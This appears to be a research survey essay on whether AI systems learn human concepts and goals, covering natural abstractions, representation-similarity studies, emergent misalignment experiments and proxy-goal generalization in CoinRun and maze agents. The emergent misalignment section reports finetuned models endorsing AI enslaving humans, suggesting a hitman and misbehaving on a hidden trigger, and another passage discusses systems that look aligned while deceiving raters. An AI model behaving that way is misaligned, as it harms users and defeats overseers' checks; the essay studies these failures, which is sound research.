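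Its main example is image recognition. A network and a person will classify ordinary photographs of apples the same way. But carefully chosen tiny changes to a photograph can make the network classify it confidently as a toaster, while a person still sees an apple. Fort and colleagues trained networks on several resolutions of each picture at once, and the changes needed to fool these networks were quite different. When a picture of a cloud was altered until it was classified as a mountain, for example, it gained a dark outline and the white of the cloud became snow, so people could see the mountain too. How far the networks shared our concepts therefore depended on their design as well as on the photographs.

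In a reply, one commenter doubts that "natural" and "convergent" are different, because nearly every learner faces the pressures that matter: to predict well and to save time and memory. The disagreement seems to be mostly about how much two learners can differ before their concepts differ too, which is an empirical question.

Some evidence comes from people, who have similar brains but don't always share concepts. A commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* describes traditional Polynesian navigators, who track a voyage by imagining a third island, which need not exist, and following its position against the stars. Western anthropologists struggled to understand this, and some supposed the island was a refuge for emergencies. The navigators found bird's-eye maps just as baffling. Another commenter therefore distinguishes the claim that there is one natural set of concepts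 from the weaker claim that there are a manageable number of useful ones, including ours. The weaker claim may be enough for designers if they can check which concept a system is using.

Researchers have measured similarities between the internal representations of different networks, though EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* describes work that questions what the scores mean. Even a perfect match between today's systems would not show that they had found the structure of reality. *An Ontology of Representations* argues that they are converging instead on the human-scale world as human instruments and theories have recorded it. This is little cause for concern for designers, because a system that gets its concept of a coin from us is more likely to have our concept. It would become a concern if later systems learned mostly from their own experiments.

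### Alignment by default

Wentworth applied these ideas to values in *Alignment By Default*. He imagined companies continuing to train larger networks and keep whatever works, without any special effort at alignment. He gave this about a 10% chance of producing an aligned system in the short term, and perhaps half that in the long term.

Wentworth's route to alignment has two stages. In the first, a network learns to predict a great deal of data about the world, and forms a simple internal representation of human values because this helps it predict people. He put the chance of this at about 70%. In the second, developers use feedback about what people want to train a system that has access to this network. The feedback is only a rough guide to people's values, but the system can score well by using the existing representation. Wentworth describes this as using human values as a proxy for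 our proxy of human values. He gave the second stage a 10–20% chance if the first succeeds. Multiplying the two gives 7–14%, hence his overall figure of about 10%.

The post that gave the 70% figure didn't make clear what was supposed to be natural. Wentworth later explained that he had meant the *inputs* to human values, the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people. His 70% covered this claim together with the natural abstraction hypothesis itself, and he raised it to at least 85%. He was much less sure that "human values" is itself a natural concept, mainly because values differ so much between cultures.

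A concept can also be natural for some learners and not for others. One commenter points out that any civilization would probably have the concept of a sphere, but only one that had dealt with humans would need a concept of the human body's shape. Human values are surely more like the human shape. But a language model is trained on a great deal of human writing, so it may well have a concept of human values even if aliens would not.

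A reviewer of the post distinguishes what people ordinarily mean by "human values" from the values an ideal philosopher would reach after very long reflection. A system that reads enough human writing will learn the ordinary notion, whether or not the natural abstraction hypothesis is true. But the ordinary notion is full of contradictions, and the reviewer would not want to live with an AI that maximized "human values" as the average YouTube video uses the phrase. He also admits that he wouldn't recognize the philosopher's notion from ten examples. If the intended goal is what the designers would want after thinking it over, it lies between these two notions, and it isn't obvious that any learner would form that concept just to predict what people do.

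Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to be disastrous, is more pessimistic. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth guesses that their main disagreement is over natural abstractions. As Wentworth understands him, Yudkowsky expects AI systems to think in concepts quite alien to ours, at least where it matters. Wentworth says that if he changed his mind on this one point, his views would look basically like Yudkowsky's.

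A reply to *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* argues that thoughts about electrons would not be surprising inside an AI, but that its concepts to do with possible actions would match ours less well, and concepts that involve its own workings less still. For example, an AI might have no concept of "easy to understand", because easiness isn't a feature of the environment and the AI has nothing like effort. This would be a serious gap in an assistant that is supposed to explain things helpfully. But a model that learns from human writing has to predict when people will get confused, so it needs some idea of what is easy for us.

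### What people say about values

A commenter on Wentworth's post objected that a network good enough at prediction to represent human values would also represent what people *say* about their values. For example, many people say they want frank criticism of their work but are hurt when they get it. If the feedback depends on what people say, a concept of what they say will fit it better than a concept of what they value.

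There may also be several such concepts, one for each group of people whose opinions differ, and only one has to match the feedback more closely than human values do. Suppose there are five, each with a one in five chance of doing so. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%.

Wentworth accepted the objection. He said it was exactly why he expected alignment by default to fail even if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, and that his 10–20% estimate had essentially come from it. When someone asked whether he had changed the estimate since, he said it still felt about right.

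The little hope Wentworth had rested on noise in the feedback. If the feedback is poor enough, a system may never discover that some other concept predicts the feedback better than human values do. But the feedback also has to be good enough to point to human values, and Wentworth warned that there may be no level of quality that meets both conditions. The noise would also have to be random, because predictable mistakes reward a system for learning its raters' habits. Careless feedback would probably contain some predictable mistakes as well as random ones.

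The commenter suggested temporarily removing the concepts of what people say, so that training would be more likely to find the concept of what they value. He didn't expect this to work. Someone would have to identify the unwanted concepts inside the network, and anyone who could do that might be able to find the right one directly. Wentworth had also considered searching for it, but he thought we might not recognize a representation of human values even if we were looking at it.

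He also worried about what developers do between training runs. If they try many methods and keep the systems that seem to behave well, they select for systems that *look* aligned, and nothing in this process detects deception. The natural abstraction hypothesis does not rule this out, because "what people will approve of" is a useful concept for anyone who has to predict people.

Others have since become more optimistic. *Alignment will happen by default* (2025) argues that AI systems are already basically trying to do what people intend. Its evidence is that the models of the time were nice and somewhat naive, and stayed that way as developers applied more reinforcement learning. (*Senses of alignment by default* explains that the phrase now also covers a different view, that companies will have commercial reasons not to release dangerous systems.) We would expect a system that had learned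 human values to be nice, but we would expect the same of a system that had learned what people approve of, as long as people could tell what it was doing. To distinguish the two kinds of system, researchers need cases in which people would approve of something only because they had misunderstood it.

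## Evidence that machines learn human concepts and act on them

Wentworth's favourite evidence for shared concepts was that a baby can learn a word from one or two examples. Psychologists have studied in detail how children work out what a parent means by a new word.

### How children learn a word from a few examples

An article in Scientific American describes a classic experiment in which Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed children a blue, U-shaped wooden toy, about two inches square, and called it a "dax". They then asked the children which of seven other toys were daxes. Some had the same shape but a different size, some were made of cloth or sponge, and some matched the first toy in size and texture but not in shape. The children mostly chose by shape. One blue wooden U gives no reason to prefer shape to colour or material, so the children must already have had this preference.

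Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) studied how the meaning of a new word narrows as examples accumulate. *Word learning as category formation* describes their task. The learner hears a new word for one or more objects, then picks out others from a grid of eight animals, eight vegetables and eight vehicles. The animals might be two Dalmatians, two other dogs and four animals that aren't dogs. If the learner hears "fep" for a single Dalmatian, the word could mean Dalmatian, dog or animal.

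Logically, there are far more possible meanings. Each of the 24 pictures either is or isn't a fep, so there are 2^24, or about 17 million, ways to sort them, and a separate picture of a Dalmatian doesn't strictly rule out any of these. Picking out one of them takes 24 bits of information, while picking out one of three takes about 1.6 bits. So if a learner considers only three meanings, more than 90% of the narrowing happens before the learner hears the word.

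People who see one Dalmatian usually extend the word to other dogs. After three Dalmatians, they tend to restrict it to Dalmatians, although all three are also dogs. Xu and Tenenbaum explain this by supposing that learners treat the examples as a random sample of the things the word covers. If a meaning covers s things, then

P(n examples | meaning) = (1/s)^n

Suppose the animals in the grid are the only ones that exist. "Dalmatian" covers two of them and "dog" covers four, so one Dalmatian as an example favours "Dalmatian" by 2 to 1, and three favour it by 8 to 1. If the learner starts out thinking "dog" three times as likely, because it is the more usual sort of word, "dog" is still more likely by 3 to 2 after one example. After three examples, "Dalmatian" is more likely by 8 to 3. *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (2005), an earlier paper by the same authors, reported evidence from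 preschoolers.

The calculation works only because the child's list of possible meanings is so short. It also matters that the parent has the same list. If the parent's word meant "Dalmatian until next Tuesday", the child would never guess it, however well she reasoned.

Children don't seem to have this ability from the start. In *The Limits of Infants' Early Word Learning*, ten-month-olds learned which of two new words went with which object after hearing them only briefly. But they mostly failed to extend the words to other objects of the same kind, and an easier version of the task gave only weak evidence that they could. Children get better at this later, possibly because learning names trains them to attend to the features that matter in their language. If so, part of the short list comes from experience, and machines that learn from the same language may be able to learn that part too.

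Even a short list of possible concepts can include more than one ordinary concept that fits the same examples. *How children generalize novel nouns* describes tasks in which a child sees a bracelet, hears that it is a "buxi", and has to say whether a necklace, which is the same kind of thing, or a tyre, which has the same shape, is also a buxi. Even young children tend to favour the same kind. But if every buxi so far had been a bracelet, the examples would not show which one a particular child would choose, just as they did not show whether the CoinRun agent had learned to pursue the coin or the wall.

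### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Children and their parents all have human brains, so a more direct test for machines is whether networks that differ in design and training organise the world in the same way.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) suggest that networks trained on either pictures or sentences are converging on a shared statistical model of the world that produces both. They compare pictures and sentences to the shadows in Plato's allegory, in which prisoners in a cave see only the shadows of real things on a wall.

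Measuring this takes some care. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, or vector, and the tenth number in one network's vectors needn't have anything to do with the tenth number in another's. Researchers therefore compare which inputs each network treats as similar. Take 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, find the ten others that a vision network places nearest to it. For its caption, find the ten other captions that a language model places nearest. The score is the average fraction of these ten neighbours that the two lists share:

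score = average over all inputs of (number of shared neighbours / 10)

Huh and colleagues found that language models that were better at predicting text had representations more similar to those of vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had representations more similar to each other. The researchers suggest that this happens because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are better at finding the best one, and a bias towards simplicity steers networks away from needlessly complicated ones.

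The best agreement between language and vision was only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether this counts as strong. This score means that the two networks' lists share an average of 1.6 of their ten neighbours. Two unrelated networks would share about 0.1 neighbours, since each neighbour on one list has a 10 in 1,023 chance of being on the other. The agreement is therefore about sixteen times chance, but the networks still disagree about most neighbours.

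Huh and colleagues also show mathematically how convergence could happen. Suppose a network learns to tell whether two observations tend to occur close together in time. In their idealized world, the best such network gives observations a and b vectors whose inner product, a standard measure of similarity, is

log [P(a | b) / P(a)] + constant

where P(a | b) is the probability of meeting a near b. If sand turns up near the sea eight times as often as it does in general, the first term is log 8. When every event in the world corresponds to exactly one picture and exactly one sentence, pictures and sentences have the same pattern of occurring together. Networks trained on either will then end up with the same similarities.

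Real pictures and sentences don't match one to one. Huh and colleagues ask how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They found that longer, more detailed captions gave better agreement with vision models, as one would expect if missing information limits convergence. This limit is a problem for alignment because honesty and helpfulness, like freedom of speech, are abstract and hard to show in a picture. In the paper's clearest match to a human concept, models that learned only from text arranged colours much as people perceive them.

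### Problems with the similarity scores

Another popular score, *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), compares two networks using all pairs of inputs at once. A table for each network records how similarly it represents the two inputs in each pair, and CKA measures how well the two tables match, with 1 for a perfect match. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that CKA can be high for networks with nothing in common.

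One cause is width, the number of entries in each vector. Two random vectors with many entries are almost always nearly perpendicular. If both networks produce such vectors, each table will have large numbers where an input is compared with itself and small ones everywhere else, so the tables look alike. With 1,024 inputs and vectors of 4,096 random numbers, the expected CKA is about 4,096 / (1,024 + 4,096) = 0.8. Vectors in trained networks are far from random, which makes the effect smaller, but it still tends to grow with network size.

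Depth also inflates the reported similarity, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. For networks with 30 and 40 layers, that is the best of 1,200 scores, some of which will be high by luck.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the captions, so that each picture goes with the wrong one, and recalculating the best match many times. They then take a threshold that these shuffled scores rarely exceed, and rescale:

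corrected score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

Gröger and colleagues count anything below the threshold as zero. They applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models. Before the correction, CKA rose steadily with the language models' ability, with a correlation of 0.86. The correction lowered that to 0.45, but the correlation between ability and shared near neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which things are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

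*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that the correction may remove real agreement. Suppose a small language model has a best match of 0.5 with a vision model and a threshold of 0.3, while a larger one has a best match of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.5. The corrected scores are 0.29 and 0.20, so the larger model looks less similar to the vision model than the small one does. This could be misleading, because the threshold tends to follow whichever layers score highest by chance, which may not be the layers that really match.

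In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correction changed a trend of 0.68 to −0.85, but the family had only three model sizes, so its trends are weak evidence by themselves. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance, corrected CKA kept the direction of its trend in all four families they studied. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

The result about near neighbours isn't entirely secure either. Shi and colleagues compared middle layers in another model family, BLOOMZ, and found that neighbour agreement rose with model size, with a trend of 0.84. Scaling the vectors differently changed the trend to −0.92. Such a large reversal from a technical choice is a reason to be cautious about claims that larger models are converging.

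*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argued that networks agree on large-scale structure too, if exact distances are ignored. For each model, the researchers connected all the inputs by the shortest possible network of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and found that different models' trees share many links. But every such tree must link each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues calculate that these links make up about 88% of the shared ones. So most of this evidence repeats the evidence about near neighbours.

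### Untrained networks

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 language models on 800 questions about mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations, and also compared untrained versions of the models with random weights. The average similarity between the networks' internal representations, measured by centered kernel alignment (CKA), was 0.864 for the untrained networks and 0.612 for the trained ones. The untrained networks also had more near neighbours in common, scoring 0.592 against 0.435 for the trained ones. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity comes from the networks' common design.

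This is a serious problem for anyone who treats a high score as evidence of learned concepts, but it doesn't show that training makes networks' concepts less alike. Two people sorting pages in a language neither can read might both sort by how the letters look and agree closely. After learning the language, they would sort by meaning and might agree less, although they would now share many concepts. An untrained language model may similarly group questions mainly by the words they have in common.

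The comparison also involves only language models reading the same text, so their agreement could come from the words they share. A vision model and a language model have no words in common, which makes the similarity between their representations of pictures and captions better evidence that training has taught both networks something about the world.

Landau and Keren argue that these scores can't determine what any internal state represents, because they compare patterns of similarity. Even if two networks match perfectly, it remains unclear whether a state means "dog" or "dog or horse in poor light", which is the same disjunction problem that arises for a single network.

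In the original CoinRun levels, for instance, a network that recorded the coin's position and another that recorded the wall's position would have the same near neighbours for every level and would get a perfect score. Landau and Keren recommend studying what the rest of the network does with a state, including how that state contributes to success and failure. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) also accepts that models share structure but rejects the Platonic account of it.

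The similarity research therefore modestly supports the idea that different learners group things in similar ways, but it doesn't show that a network has our concept of honesty. Conversations with current language models are probably better evidence that one does, because the models can usually explain why a true statement is misleading, or why a lie about a surprise party is harmless.

### Having a concept without acting on it

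As Soares argued about happiness, a system can have a concept without pursuing it. A con artist, for example, has to understand honesty well enough to predict what an honest person would say.

Usama and Chang tested whether information that models share affects their answers. They trained a probe on one model's internal activity to predict whether that model would answer a question correctly. When applied to other models, the probe was right 66% of the time. Removing the information from a model's internal activity changed only 1.5% of its answers, and 5.5% in a test on a larger set of questions. They conclude that models contain this information but don't use it.

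The experiment illustrates the distinction but gives only weak support for the conclusion. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time, so the probe had found very little information to remove. Information about whether an answer is right also doesn't necessarily help produce that answer. For example, a student may feel sure of a historical date but would give the same date without that feeling.

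A more informative experiment would change which concepts a model acts on while leaving its knowledge mostly unchanged. Some researchers accidentally did something like this.

### Emergent misalignment

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained language models to write insecure code and found that the models began to behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026) gives a fuller account. The researchers took GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that already behaved well, and trained it further on 6,000 programming requests. Each answer was only code with a security flaw, with no comment or warning. For example, a user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also lets anyone on the computer change the copy.

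The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new programming requests, as expected. The researchers also asked it open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% before the training. It said that AI should enslave humans, and suggested that someone tired of her husband might hire a hitman. The rate was about 50% for the more capable GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect. Because the researchers selected the questions, these rates don't measure how often the models would misbehave in ordinary use.

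Training on secure code did not have this effect. Nor did training on the *same insecure code* when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. So insecure code alone can't be the cause. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the assistant's apparent intention, which is bad if it slips a flaw into a stranger's program but helpful if it writes one for a teacher.

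In another experiment, the training data contained only lists of numbers. The researchers had an "evil" version of a model continue sequences of numbers, and it often chose numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666 and 911. They then trained GPT-4o on the sequences without mentioning their source. It too gave misaligned answers, especially when a question was formatted like the training data. Other researchers got misalignment rates of up to 40% by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports.

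The result has held up in newer models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that training on insecure code made GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 less aligned, based on 240 answers to open questions from each version.

Betley and colleagues found that these models typically still refused openly harmful requests, unlike models trained to comply with such requests. A model that refuses to help with an obvious crime but volunteers dangerous advice to a bored user seems to have some grasp of harm but not to act on it reliably.

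It is less clear that the models acquired a new *goal*. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as diffuse rather than goal-directed, and distinguish it from goal misgeneralization. A model that praises dictators in one answer and gives bad medical advice in another may not be pursuing any goal.

### Why the models learned the broader lesson

The 6,000 examples fit two simple rules, "write insecure code, and otherwise behave as before" and "behave badly". The researchers expected the models to learn the first, but to some extent the models learned the second.

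A bias towards simplicity might explain this. If a model already has a concept of bad behaviour, "behave badly" takes little extra information, while the narrower rule needs an additional condition about code. The training examples contain only coding requests, so they give the model no reason to add that condition. This explanation is a conjecture, but it also predicts that models could learn a condition if the data required one. Consistent with this, Betley and colleagues trained models that gave misaligned answers only when a particular trigger, such as a specific word, appeared in the user's message.

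Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for the narrower solution by varying the training schedule. They found no strong run that fitted the training data equally well and was better aligned on other questions. They could also use a model's internal activity from before the narrow training, when it had only read the questions, to partly predict which ones it would later answer badly. So the misbehaviour depends on how the model already organises what it knows.

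*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a rival explanation, that narrow training weakens a model's earlier safety training more than it teaches the model to be bad. But Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a version of Qwen2.5-Coder that had only learned to continue text and had never had safety training. After the narrow training, this model answered everything with code, so they had to put their questions inside a piece of code. Loss of safety training therefore can't fully explain the effect, though it might still contribute in other models.

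These results give some support to the idea of natural abstractions. The models apparently connected flawed code, unlucky numbers and dangerous medical advice, as people would. They did so from a few thousand examples that also fitted a huge number of other rules, most of them unrelated to bad behaviour. If models can learn a broad concept of bad conduct this easily, they might learn good conduct easily too.

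The same experiments also support the sceptic's worry. Experienced researchers chose a narrow task and got the behaviour they had asked for, but they also got much worse behaviour, which they would have missed if they had tested the model only on programming. A designer who mistakenly rewards a little bad conduct, perhaps because nobody noticed a flaw in the code, may change how the system behaves everywhere.

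I would not call these two conclusions rivals, because they concern different steps of the proxy argument.

The concept-learning experiments are evidence against the idea that a learner given finitely many examples has no way to choose among the countless rules that fit them. They don't refute the fifth step, that agreement is guaranteed only on cases the examples covered, because the open questions about husbands and world rulers concerned cases nobody had sampled.

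There is also some doubt about how unified the models' misbehaviour is. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight models and 13 sets of training data for eight kinds of misbehaviour. Models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. If training simply switched on one concept of badness, the models would probably misbehave in more similar ways. They add that the usual tests can count a loss of ability as misalignment, and that the measured rates depend on the choice of questions and judge.

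### Whether good conduct spreads as easily

If a few thousand bad examples can make a model worse in general, perhaps a few thousand good ones can make it better. This is harder to test because the experimenter has to start with a model that behaves badly. GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the open questions before its extra training, so training on secure code couldn't have improved its score.

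*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports such a test, in which researchers made models misaligned through narrow training and then trained them on aligned examples. A few aligned examples seemed to remove the misalignment, but a difference in length between the aligned and misaligned examples explained most of this rapid recovery. After the researchers evened out the lengths while keeping the meaning, they could repeatedly push models into misalignment and back.

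So good examples can undo the effects of bad ones, at least for a while, but more bad examples can reverse the improvement. The researchers also found only limited evidence of a stable internal sign of misalignment, and suggest that some of the reported behaviour reflects superficial features of the data and the tests. A designer would want good conduct to survive further training on unrelated tasks, and models that switch back and forth so readily give little reason to expect that. The length effect is another reason for caution, because the researchers thought they were teaching the models about good conduct when the models were responding in large part to the length of the answers.

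## Whether holding up under changed conditions is a difference of degree or of kind

The last step of the proxy argument is that accidental and genuine alignment differ only in how far the agreement with the intended goal extends. If a few more training examples can undo a model's good conduct, most people would say it was never really aligned. A defender of the argument would say it was aligned over a limited range of situations, which is the only way anything can be aligned.

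### Measuring agreement

The *region of agreement* between two goals is the set of situations in which the same act best serves both. Its *coverage* is the probability that a situation falls in that set. In the original CoinRun levels, where the coin always lay next to the right-hand wall, "get the coin" and "reach the wall" have a coverage of 100%. If the designers move the coin in one level out of fifty, coverage falls to about 98%. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a similar measure, α, which is the share of levels in which an agent that pursues the proxy can lose a substantial amount of true reward. Coverage is roughly 1 − α.

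On the *degree view*, accidental and genuine alignment differ only in coverage. One attraction of this view is that testers can estimate coverage. If a system's goal has 99.9% coverage, the chance of finding no disagreement in 3,000 randomly chosen situations is 0.999^3000, or about 5%. So testers who find none can be fairly confident that coverage is at least 99.9%.

But this holds only for situations that come up in the same way as the ones tested. Coverage depends on how often each situation occurs, so for the same two goals it can be 100% in training and 5% after release.

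### Why the goals agree

A radio-controlled clock and an ordinary kitchen clock can both show the right time all summer. When the official time changes in autumn, the radio-controlled clock changes too, and the kitchen clock is an hour fast. The kitchen clock had been right because someone set it correctly and the official time hadn't changed since, whereas the radio-controlled clock was right because it takes its time from a signal.

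The rival to the degree view is that this kind of difference is what matters for AI systems too. We can test whether a system's agreement with the intended goal is accidental by asking whether the system would still follow that goal if the goal changed.

Two agents' behavior can match the intended goal equally often but for different reasons. Suppose the coin is next to the wall in 98% of levels, and one agent always runs to the wall. Another agent goes for the coin wherever it is, but fails to recognize it in the 2% of levels with a purple background. Both collect 98% of the coins. If the designers put every coin in a random place, the first agent will miss most of them and the second will still miss about 2%.

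A defender of the degree view can reply that the agents now differ in coverage, so coverage still describes the difference. But both agents had the same coverage in training, so nobody could have predicted the new figures from the old ones. Someone who knew what each agent was responding to could have predicted them. When conditions change, designers therefore need to know the reason for the agreement, which they cannot learn from coverage in training.

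### The moved coin

Consider what happens when an experimenter moves the coin for the coin-seeker, the wall-seeker and the agent that switches from coins to walls at its millionth level:

| Agent | Coin next to the wall | Coin on a ledge | Coin on a ledge, after a million levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-seeker | gets the coin | gets the coin | gets the coin |
| Wall-seeker | gets the coin | runs past it | runs past it |
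| Millionth-level agent | gets the coin | gets the coin | runs past it |

Tests under changed conditions therefore work well against ordinary rivals such as the wall-seeker but not against deviant ones, because a sceptic can always invent a rival that depends on something the experimenter did not vary.

Designers have to rule out deviant rival goals in other ways, such as by relying on learning methods' bias against goals that need extra conditions, or by checking that the agent cannot count levels. Once a coin-seeker has passed the test, a sceptic may object that its goal could still change at the millionth level, but this replaces a fault that designers often find with one that training is very unlikely to produce.

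The millionth-level agent also shows that having the right reason isn't enough. It really does follow the coin for its first 999,999 levels, and this is no more a coincidence than a night nurse's attention to a patient before her shift ends. The agent is flawed because it will then stop following the coin.

### Training on more varied levels

Designers who can move the coin in a test can also move it in training. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was placed at random. Random placement in just 2% of levels made the agents much better at getting the coin in tests where it could be anywhere, and larger shares helped more.

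An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes, so the researchers also measured how often an agent would collect an invisible coin. Even the agents that had always found the coin next to the wall in training missed a visible coin slightly less often than an agent would miss an invisible one, so the coin may have influenced them a little.

The same approach worked less well in a maze. A simulated mouse trained with the cheese always in the top right-hand corner went to that corner in tests, wherever the cheese was. The researchers then trained mice with the cheese at random places in a region around the corner, and made the region larger for each new mouse. The mice got better at finding cheese elsewhere as the region grew, but they still used location as a guide until it was quite large. One plausible reason is that when the region is small, going to the corner still brings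 a mouse close to the cheese.

The CoinRun result suggests that a learned goal can agree with the intended one outside the situations the examples covered. The game generates its levels at random, so few test levels can have closely matched any of the 2% of training levels with a moved coin. If each example had brought the two goals into agreement only in its own situation, the agents would hardly have improved. They did much better because they had learned to respond to the coin.

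Shah and colleagues varied the length of training instead. In their Monster Gridworld, an agent gains a point for each apple it collects and loses a point whenever a monster catches it. Shields earn no points, but when a monster runs into an agent that has one, both the monster and the shield disappear. The best strategy is to collect shields while monsters are around and apples once the monsters are gone.

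The researchers trained agents on games of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on games of 200. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so an agent trained only on 25-step games has little reason to learn when to stop collecting shields. In the 200-step tests, this agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so it collected fewer apples. The 100-step agent behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200 steps.

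The 25-step agent's training contained evidence of the right goal, since it earned points for apples and never for shields. But preferring shields lost it few points in short games, so training put little pressure on it to change. Its behaviour in the test was somewhere between always preferring shields and preferring them only when there are monsters. This result favours the degree view, since there seems to be a range of possible goals between the proxy and the intended one.

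### Looking for the levels where the agent does worst

Designers often won't know which feature to vary. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried a method that doesn't require them to know what the proxy is. It uses *regret*, which is how far the agent falls short of the best possible result in a level:

regret = best achievable reward − the agent's reward

While the agent learns to get more reward, a second program, the *adversary*, searches for levels where the agent has high regret and gives it more of them. If a mouse always goes to the corner, the adversary will give it more mazes with the cheese somewhere else. This training aims for *minimax regret*, the lowest possible worst-case regret.

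The researchers prove that ordinary training, which aims for a high average reward, can leave a proxy in place. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 0.5% of mazes, and training gets within 1% of the best possible average. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.5%, so training may settle on it. Rare levels therefore don't help if failing them lowers the average reward by less than the error training leaves anyway.

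They also prove that minimax regret prevents this. Some policy does as well as possible in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. If training gets within 1% of that, the agent's regret is at most 1% in every level, so its average regret is also at most 1%, however often each level comes up later.

This would rule out some deviant rivals too. If an agent went to the wall whenever a certain pattern appeared in a level, a perfect adversary would find a level with that pattern, but in practice no program can search every possible level. The proof also covers only levels within the game's design. And the agents it considers keep no record of earlier levels, so it doesn't address a goal that changes at the millionth level.

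The experiments varied the share of informative levels in training from 0% to 100%. In one maze game the proxy was a corner, and in another it was a dish on which the cheese usually lay. A third game used keys and chests. Ordinary training led to the wrong goal unless about 10% of levels were informative in the corner and keys games, or about 1% in the dish game. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods succeeded when 1% of levels were informative.

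The strongest combination of methods succeeded in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was informative. But it relied on a separate program to calculate the best possible result for each level, and designers usually lack such help. In the keys game, when the same adversary had to estimate the best result from the agent's past scores, it did worse than ordinary training. The estimates were poor because the agent rarely got a high score in the informative levels by chance.

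The methods could also fail when no informative levels appeared, because the adversary had nothing to select. Adversaries that could edit levels sometimes solved this by creating informative ones. The methods also require that designers can train the agent in the informative levels and that the reward is correct there, which is harder to ensure when human raters provide the rewards.

The researchers also mapped part of the region of agreement by putting the cheese in each of 122 positions in a single maze and recording where a trained mouse still found it. With better methods or more informative training levels, the mouse succeeded in a larger share of positions. Many mice evidently find the cheese in some positions and not in others, which puts them between a mouse that ignores it and one that always finds it.

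### What an agent must know in order to hold up

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that does well under a very wide range of changes must have learned an approximate *causal model* of its environment. A causal model specifies what would happen if someone changed one part of the environment. For example, a barometer reading helps predict rain, but a causal model also implies that turning the needle by hand won't change the weather.

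Their proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose that an agent has to decide whether to take an umbrella. Taking it is worth 6 points more than leaving it if it rains, and 4 points less if it stays dry. Let p be the probability of rain. An experimenter now leaves the weather alone with probability q and otherwise keeps the street dry, and tells the agent what q is. The average advantage of taking the umbrella is

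6pq − 4(1 − pq) = 10pq − 4

This is zero when pq = 0.4. If the agent starts taking the umbrella when q rises above 0.5, the experimenter can work out that p is 0.8, although the agent never stated a probability. The experimenter can combine many such changes to recover both the probabilities and which things cause which.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent makes one decision, which doesn't affect the environment. (Richens and Everitt expect that this assumption could go.)
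- The best decision depends on what the environment is like.
- The agent has low regret under every change of a certain kind to any part of the environment, and under every random mixture of such changes.
- The agent knows which change has occurred.

The theorem also has exceptions, such as an environment where one factor affects only how much the results vary and not their average, so the best decision never depends on it. But these exceptions require such precise coincidences that they have probability zero. When the agent's regret is small but not zero, the recovered model is approximate, with an error roughly proportional to the regret.

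Richens and Everitt measure regret against a goal that they fix in advance and assume they know, and they don't consider changes to it. If the goal is to get the coin, a wall-seeker has high regret as soon as the coin moves, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem applies only to an agent that already acts as the goal requires under all of these changes. It shows what such an agent must know, but it assumes that the agent's behavior agrees with the goal. It therefore doesn't show that an agent which holds up under so many changes must have learned the right goal.

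The umbrella example shows why an experimenter has to know an agent's goal before inferring its beliefs. An agent that thinks rain has a probability of 0.5, and loses only 2 points by carrying an umbrella on a dry day, would also change its mind at q = 0.5. An experimenter who is wrong about the agent's goal will therefore be wrong about its beliefs. Another test could distinguish the two agents. If a machine makes it rain with a known probability and otherwise keeps the street dry, the original agent will start taking an umbrella at 40% and the other at 25%. So varying the conditions can also reveal what an agent wants, but this theorem is not about that.

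Richens and Everitt also prove that an agent with a good causal model can use it to pursue any goal in the same environment. So an agent that seeks the wall could have a perfect model of how coins lead to points and not use it.

The theorem still counts against one version of the degree view. If an agent agrees with the intended goal under enough changes, its success can't depend only on things that happened to occur together in training. It must have learned what causes what, so an agent with wide enough coverage also differs in how it succeeds.

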